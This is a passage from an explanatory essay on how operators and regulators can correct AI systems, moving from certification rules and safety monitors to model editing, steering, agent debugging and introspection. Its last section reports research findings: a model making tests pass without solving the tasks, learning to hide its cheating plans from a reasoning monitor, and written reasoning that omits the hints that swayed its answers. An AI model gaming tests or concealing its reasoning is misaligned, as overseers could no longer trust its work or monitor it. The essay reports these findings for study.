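2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The manufacturer of a program that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it on readings from a new sensor, test it on 5,000 recordings it has never processed, and release the new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the irregular heartbeats. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. If the manufacturer also wants the program to detect heart failure, it has to return to the FDA, because that would be a new purpose.

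This allows a certified system to change, but only the manufacturer can correct the rules, and a doctor who discovers a fault can only report it. The plan also works best for foreseeable changes, while many conceptual bugs exist because nobody foresaw them. For example, the Edinburgh experts could hardly have planned a correction for gauges they had not thought to mention.

Another American rule, from a 2016 law, comes closer to Michie and Johnston's demand. It excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that displayed its rules, as MYCIN did, would have a good argument that it met this condition. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to make software show its reasoning,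 but it doesn't require that doctors be able to change that reasoning.

### Aircraft and nuclear power stations

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* describes trials of an MD-11 airliner that used its engines to steer, which would be valuable if the ordinary control surfaces failed. A neural network translated the pilot's usual commands for pitch, bank and yaw into differences in thrust that would have the same effect. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, but it continued to adapt during the flight, so no test on the ground could cover the exact version that landed the aircraft.

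The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but excludes those that keep learning in service. Developers train the model, then freeze it for approval. The agency also asks developers to give users explanations they can follow in the time available. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes between AI that has finished learning before use and AI that learns during operation.

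Nuclear regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles on AI in 2024. They advise developers to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much it can do without a person. The US regulator's 2023 strategic plan sets out a scale of autonomy, from AI that helps a person decide to AI that decides without human intervention. Neither document specifies which powers operators must have. A plant must still meet existing rules for safety systems, whatever technology it uses.

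### No duty to make the reasoning correctable

The rules and guidance differ most in the people they allow to change a system:

| Rule or guidance | What the operator should be able to do | Who can change the rules or model |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, on modification | No additional power | Engineers, after analysis and retesting |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stop the system, overrule it and interpret its output | Mainly the provider |
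| FDA change plans | No additional power | The manufacturer, within the approved plan |
| US exemption for advisory software | See the basis for a recommendation | The software's maker |
| European aviation guidance | Receive usable explanations | The developer, before approval |
| Joint nuclear principles | Depends on the risk and the AI's autonomy | Depends on the plant's existing controls |

None of these standards or regulators requires that operators be able to correct a system's reasoning. The law comes closer to requiring that people be able to see it. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes a French law that requires the government to disclose the data behind an algorithmic decision, the parameters and their weights, and the operations the algorithm carried out. A citizen could use this information to challenge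 the decision, but not to edit the algorithm.

Beaudouin and colleagues also expected explanations to become a requirement for safety certification, much as Michie and Johnston had. They point out that storing a record of each decision can conflict with privacy rules and that a more explainable system may be less accurate. They would require an explanation only where its benefits outweigh such drawbacks.

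The fixed-version problem is a good reason not to require rule corrections, but a poor reason to leave out case corrections. If a system carries a false belief from one decision to the next, a regulator could reasonably require a way to withdraw that belief.

### Three ways to keep a certificate valid

The simplest policy is to allow no changes between approvals. The evidence then still applies, and everyone knows which version is running. But a known fault stays in every copy until the next approval, and operators have to work around it. The managers of Deep Space 1 could accept this when they rejected the patch for Remote Agent, but a fault in a hospital's dosing program could harm a patient every week while the manufacturer prepared its evidence.

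Adding a simple, independent safety channel allows more freedom. In one version, which the IEC calls a safety bag, a monitor built to a different specification runs on a separate computer and keeps the main computer's actions safe, though not necessarily correct. At the gas plant, the monitor might shut off the supply whenever the pressure passed a fixed limit, whatever the main program advised. The hardware that blocked the Therac-20's beam did a similar job.

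Suppose the main program makes an unsafe decision once in 100 demands, and the monitor misses one unsafe decision in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an unsafe decision gets through once in 100,000 demands. By the IEC's arithmetic, engineers could demonstrate the two rates separately, each with 99.9 per cent confidence, in about 7,600 trials in total. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 for a single program would take 690,000 trials. Testing the two separately is not enough if both rely on the same faulty sensor, because their failures are then not independent.

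The safety bag also changes what an authority has to certify. If operators can rewrite the main program's rules, nobody can be sure that the program still errs only once in 100 demands, so the authority can rely only on the monitor. To guarantee only one error in 100,000 demands, the monitor would have to be that reliable by itself, which may be achievable for a device that compares a pressure with a limit. Operators could then correct the main program's rules without invalidating the certificate, because safety would no longer depend on those rules.

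Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, supports separate protection of this kind. Dobbe considers it dangerous to rely solely on an AI system's own model for safety, and argues that engineers should expect the model to fail and examine the measures that take over when it does. The protection can also be a limit on where people use the system. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe suggests either designing the system to detect such predictable hazards or restricting it to situations where its errors cannot become dangerous.

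A safety bag works only if engineers can define an unsafe state simply and the system has a safe state to move to, such as shutting off a gas supply. For systems with no safe state, such as an aircraft in flight, IEC suggests running several differently designed programs and choosing between their answers, which is more complicated. Medical advice is harder still, because a dose can be within the permitted range but wrong for the patient.

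Of the three policies, only approving changes in advance lets the certified reasoning itself improve between approvals. So far it mainly serves manufacturers, but an authority could extend it to operators by approving a test on stored cases, like the MYCIN team's, instead of a list of changes. A new rule would have to concern a permitted subject and leave the program's advice unchanged on every case except those where an expert had agreed that the old advice was wrong. A computer could run thousands of cases through a small rule base quickly enough for the test to be useful in some emergencies.

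The test would catch a bad rule only if the rule failed on a stored case. At the gas plant, the test would reject the operator's new rule because of case C, and he would have to mark the indicator as faulty for that night instead. If nobody had recorded case C, the rule would pass.

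## Rules learned from data: what can be read, changed and self-reported

A program learned rules for diagnosing soybean disease from diagnosed cases, each described by 35 facts about the plant and its field. The rules got only one of the new cases wrong. They did better than the rules written by the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen, even after he had reworked his, and he adopted the program's rules as his reference in place of his own. *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976) describes the study. Michie took the study as an early sign that learned rules could be valuable for people to read, regardless of how well they ran on a machine.

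Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, print one of the learned rules from a later version of the system. The rule diagnoses purple seed stain when either of two sets of conditions is met. The first set has eight conditions, including that the seeds are discoloured purple. The second requires only that the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. A pathologist who read the rule could object that the second set doesn't mention purple. That set may have worked because no other disease in the study met its three conditions, but a farmer's plant might have a disease that was not in the study.

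The first choice of the learned rules was right in 97.6 per cent of 340 cases, against 71.8 per cent for rules that experts had stated. When the alternatives that each set offered are also counted, the learned rules included the right disease in every case and the experts' rules in 96.9 per cent. The experts' rules therefore seldom left out the right disease, but they ranked the candidates poorly.

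### Splitting a problem into parts that people can read

Most learned rules were much harder to read than these. Michie's group worked with ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees, in which the answer to each test leads to another test or to a decision. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) illustrates such a tree with the choice of whether to use an umbrella. If the weather is dry or blustery, the decision is not to use it. If the weather is wet, the next test is whether you are sheltered and, if not, whether you are already soaked. The decision is to use the umbrella only if you are neither.

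ID3 builds a decision tree that fits a few examples, tests it on the rest, adds some of the examples it gets wrong to the working set, and then builds a new tree from scratch. Quinlan used it to recognise chess positions in which one side would soon lose its knight or be checkmated. ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree of 84 tests, which ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand. A chess master who examined the tree could not understand any part of it. Michie reported that his industrial associates had met the same problem in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards.

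Alen Shapiro, Michie's doctoral student at Edinburgh (and not the Ehud Shapiro who wrote about algorithmic debugging), tried to keep learned trees readable by a method called structured induction:

1. An expert names the few facts that matter most to the decision.
2. If a programmer cannot write code to work out one of those facts directly, it becomes a smaller problem, and the expert names the facts that decide it in turn.
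3. Starting with the smallest problems, the expert supplies examples and ID3 learns a short tree for each. The expert corrects the tree with more examples until he is satisfied.
4. Each solved problem gets a name and serves as a single fact in the problem above it.

He tested the method on a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one square from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. The task is to decide whether White, who is to move, can win. The top-level tree tests, for example, whether White can safely capture the rook and whether Black can delay the pawn. The question about delay has its own tree, which includes tests for a threat of mate or a double attack. The program could print each question and answer as it worked through a position, so a player could see which test had decided the answer.

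After about four weeks' work, the rules gave wrong answers for 1,918 of the 209,718 legal positions. Six more weeks, with the former Scottish champion Danny Kopec supplying examples, reduced the number to 15. Shapiro found those 15 by comparing the rules with a complete table of answers that a computer had calculated separately. The printed commentary then let him correct them all in under two hours, when errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long. The comparison also revealed an error in the table, which had listed a stalemate as a win.

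The structured rules needed 61 examples, while ID3 needed 175 to learn an equally accurate tree without the expert's divisions. Unstructured trees learned from only those 61 examples averaged 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 62 per cent for always answering "won". The unstructured trees used about 15 per cent less computing to run than the more readable structured rules.

Even readable rules could give a misleading explanation. In two positions where White had already been checkmated, the rules correctly classified the position as not won for White, but through tests for something else. To prevent this, Shapiro wanted experts to be able to specify the order of the tests. He also found that people could follow a tree only if it had no more than about seven tests, arranged in a single line.

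Structured induction has been used in practical software. Michie describes WILLARD, a system that forecast severe thunderstorms using thirty small sets of rules. Its builders developed it from about 140 examples, and it could explain its forecasts. But the method requires an expert who can divide the problem into parts with familiar names. That is feasible for a chess ending or a storm, and much less so for recognising a face or answering any question a person might type.

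### What a neural network takes away

A neural network can learn such tasks without anyone dividing them up. It turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a series of many layers, and turns the last layer's numbers into an output. During training, a program adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs match the examples or earn high scores. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word, may have hundreds of billions of weights.

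A doctor who disputed MYCIN's Rule 037 could point to it, and an expert could delete it without changing Rule 036. A neural network has no separate rules like these. Each weight contributes to many outputs, and each output depends on many weights, so an operator can inspect every weight but can't tell which ones to change or what else those changes would affect.

Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, distinguish two ways of explaining a system that has learned its rules from data. Transparency exposes the system's workings, for example by displaying activity inside the network. A post-hoc explanation justifies the output afterwards, for example by showing a similar case from the training data. A post-hoc explanation may persuade users or help them spot a mistake, but they cannot fix the system by changing the explanation,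 because the system did not use it to reach its answer.

### Models with concepts that a user can reset

One substitute is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its first part scores concepts that people have named, and its second part makes a decision from those scores. A model that identifies birds might score "black wings" at 0.9 and "hooked beak" at 0.2 before choosing a species. A user who sees that the beak is hooked can change the 0.2 to 1, and the second part decides again. This is a case correction, because the model will make the same mistake with the next hooked beak.

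The benefit depends heavily on who does the correcting. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on a synthetic task about robots. The basic model was right 83.9 per cent of the time without help, and did better with corrections:

| Concepts corrected in each case | Corrections always right | Expert's corrections | Language model's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one | 95.2% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
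| Up to three | 96.6% | 89.0% | 85.1% |
| All | 97.3% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

Correcting one concept perfectly removed about 70 per cent of the errors, while an expert's correction of one concept removed a little over a third. Letting the expert correct three concepts brought no further gain.

Corrections worked badly in some more elaborate designs. In ECBM, a single correct change lowered accuracy from 86.9 to 83.4 per cent. In ProbCBM, a single change made no difference. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with one of two stored patterns, for "present" and "absent", but training had left the two almost identical, so the second part of the model received nearly the same signal after a correction as before.

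Another problem is leakage, in which the scores carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the bird model has learned to score black wings at 0.7 for crows and 0.9 for blackbirds. A user would read both scores as "yes", but the second part of the model uses the difference to tell the species apart. If the user corrects the score to 1, it accurately describes the wings but no longer carries that information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts could increase a model's errors for this reason.

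Builders can reduce leakage by penalising any information in the scores beyond what the concepts require. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained this way improved steadily as each group of concepts was corrected. The researchers simulated the user by copying in the true values, so they tested only perfect corrections and didn't measure how often people would supply them.

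A test of models that describe an image in a written caption has a similar weakness. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the kinds of image the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the correct answer's list. A user could do the same only if he already knew what the picture showed, and then he could simply overrule the model.

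### Changing a stored fact

Another approach looks for where an existing network stores a particular fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a sentence about a landmark, scrambled the model's internal representation of the landmark's name, and then restored the original activity at one point at a time. They inferred that the model was retrieving the fact at the points where this brought back the right answer. They then altered the weights of one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

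A small example shows why such an edit can spread. Suppose a layer represents each landmark by two numbers. To get a score for "Paris", it multiplies them by two weights, 8 and 4, and adds the results.

1. The Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), so its score is 8.
2. The Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 4.8 plus 3.2, which is also 8.
3. To move the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, an editor changes the first weight from 8 to 0. The tower's score falls to 0.
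4. The Louvre's score falls to 3.2, although nobody meant to move the Louvre.

The two landmarks share a weight because their representations overlap. Here the editor could keep the edit from affecting the Louvre by raising the second weight to 10. Meng and colleagues did something similar on a large scale, choosing the change that would least disturb a sample of other inputs. But a layer has to handle far more facts than it has dimensions, so no edit can leave all the others unchanged.

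An edit may also change too little. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and no longer say that a visitor to Paris can walk to it. A truth maintenance system would find those consequences through its recorded dependencies, but a network has no such record. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested the effects of edits on related facts in 2023 and found that the methods of the time often failed to change them consistently. Stating the new fact in the model's input worked better. This is closer to a case correction, because it doesn't affect anyone else's conversation.

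In a later, stricter test, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier evaluations. The earlier evaluations had given the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, which hid many failures. The paper also found that the methods broke down when used to make 1,000 edits in sequence. An operator who edited a model routinely could therefore damage it even if every correction was true.

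### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering changes the numbers that pass through a network while it runs and leaves the weights alone. A common method has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that show some quality, such as politeness, and on texts that lack it, recording the activity in one layer.
2. Subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first. The difference is a direction associated with politeness.
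3. Add some multiple of that direction to the layer's activity whenever the model produces text.

An operator could switch this off at once, so it is easier to reverse than an edit to the weights. But it would adjust a general tendency, and the operator could not use it to withdraw one specific false belief.

In May 2024 Anthropic researchers described a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. Later that year, Anthropic researchers tested patterns connected with social bias. Steering within a moderate range did little harm to the model's general abilities, but steering outside that range reduced them. Some patterns also affected kinds of bias not covered by their labels, so an operator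 who relied on the label would have changed more than he intended.

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways of making two small open models bring a chosen concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method tested. Steering may still be useful if a model ignores its instructions, but this comparison gives an operator little reason to try it first.

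### Pausing an agent and rewriting its steps

The closest substitute for MYCIN's CHANGE command edits messages instead of weights. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that carries out a task in steps. Several agents may divide a task and send each other messages in ordinary language. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that lets users pause the agents, read their messages, and send a new message to one agent or to all of them. Users can also return to an earlier message, edit it, and rerun the task from there. An overview of the conversation helps them find their place in a long run.

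Suppose three agents are organising a conference. The first reports that a hall holds 800 people, although the hall's website gives 300. The second orders lunch for 800, and the third drafts the invitations. With a tool like this, the user can go back to the first agent's message, change 800 to 300, and rerun the other two. This corrects the error and the work that depended on it, and the user doesn't need to understand the models' weights.

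This is a real case correction, though it has two weaknesses that MYCIN's did not. First, resetting the conversation does not undo actions already taken, such as any invitations the third agent has sent. Second, the new run may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the edit, because language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so a better result is only weak evidence that the user found the right mistake. In MYCIN, the same answers and rules always led to the same conclusion.

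### Models that check their own answers

An operator can ask a language model to look for its own errors. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this with GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. The model first got 95.5 per cent right. After it reviewed its answers without outside feedback, the score fell to 91.5 per cent, and after a second review to 89 per cent, because it had changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and an operator with a new problem does not have those answers.

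Developers then began to train models for this by giving them problems whose answers a program could check and rewarding them for correct answers. Models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, often write out a long attempt, review it and change their approach before answering. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general claim about language models. The improvement still came from an outside standard, which developers applied during training instead of at run time.

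*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested a narrower weakness by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average across 14 models, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it unprompted. Similarly, some participants in the flat-price experiments did not notice the extra bathrooms until a message told them to look.

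Operators would want a self-diagnosing system to check its answers without being prompted. They can type "Wait" themselves, but only if they already suspect an error, and a model pressed to reconsider a sound answer may abandon it. As with the rule checkers, agreement between two passes by one model is poor evidence that either is right, since both draw on the same knowledge, including any mistakes in it.

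### Finding the step where an agent failed

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the step that caused a group of agents to fail at a task. The researchers collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive mistake in each failure, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have led to success.

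They tried giving a model the whole record at once, having it go through the record step by step, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. The last method resembles Ehud Shapiro's divide and query, which relied on a person to answer correctly, but here a language model answers instead. The best results were 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the exact step.

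Those figures come from models of early 2025, and later models may well do better. The gap between the two figures still matters for correction, because an operator who knows the research agent was at fault can tell whose work to inspect, but to use a tool like AGDebugger he also has to choose a message to edit. If he edits a later symptom, such as the order for 800 lunches, the original mistake remains and can spoil the next step too.

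### What models can report about their internal activity

A model might help more if it could detect a fault in its own processing. Testing this is difficult, because a model trained on human writing can produce a convincing description of inner life whether or not anything inside it matches. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by creating an internal event whose content he already knew:

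1. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. He added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. He asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In control trials with nothing injected, it hardly ever claimed to detect anything. This is evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but an alarm that missed four faults in five under the best conditions would be of little use to an operator.

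Another of Lindsey's experiments is more troubling for self-diagnosis. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. If he first injected the concept of that word into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. Changing the state that the model drew on for its report also changed the report, and a fault inside a real system could distort its self-report in the same way.

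Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) got less encouraging results when they asked 21 open models to judge the grammar of sentences and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access. But Macar and colleagues (2026) found that open models could detect injected concepts, and that this ability came from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Detection improved when they suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests, so standard questioning may understate what models can detect.

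None of these models had to find and repair a naturally occurring fault. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI systems working as researchers had mitigated ten target failures. This is repair during development, so it belongs with Michie's second cycle of refinement, back at the laboratory, though machines now do some of the work there. It may shorten the wait for a better version, but it does not let the person in charge of a running system correct the case in front of him.

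### Written reasoning and stored traces

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result can look much like the trace that MYCIN recorded as it worked. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues describe a modern trace in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, for robots controlled by explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The program stores an event whenever it adopts a belief, selects a plan or carries out an action. If a user asks why the robot did something, the program looks up the plan that included the action, then the belief that led it to select that plan. It translates these stored events into English without inventing any.

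A language model's written reasoning is part of its output, and it affects the answer because the model uses the words it has already written to choose the next ones. But much of the calculation behind each word never appears in the text. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. Preece and colleagues would class this explanation as post-hoc, since it describes how people add rather than how the model reached its answer.

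A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A in new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions for two later models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

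An operator who finds a doubtful step in written reasoning that ends in a wrong diagnosis can rewrite the step and have the model continue from there. If the diagnosis depended on that step, it should change. Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning, and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly from task to task. Where the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, editing the text does not correct the system.

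Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote down what it was going to do, so a second model that read its reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating. Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning may therefore remove the warning its reasoning once gave. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.
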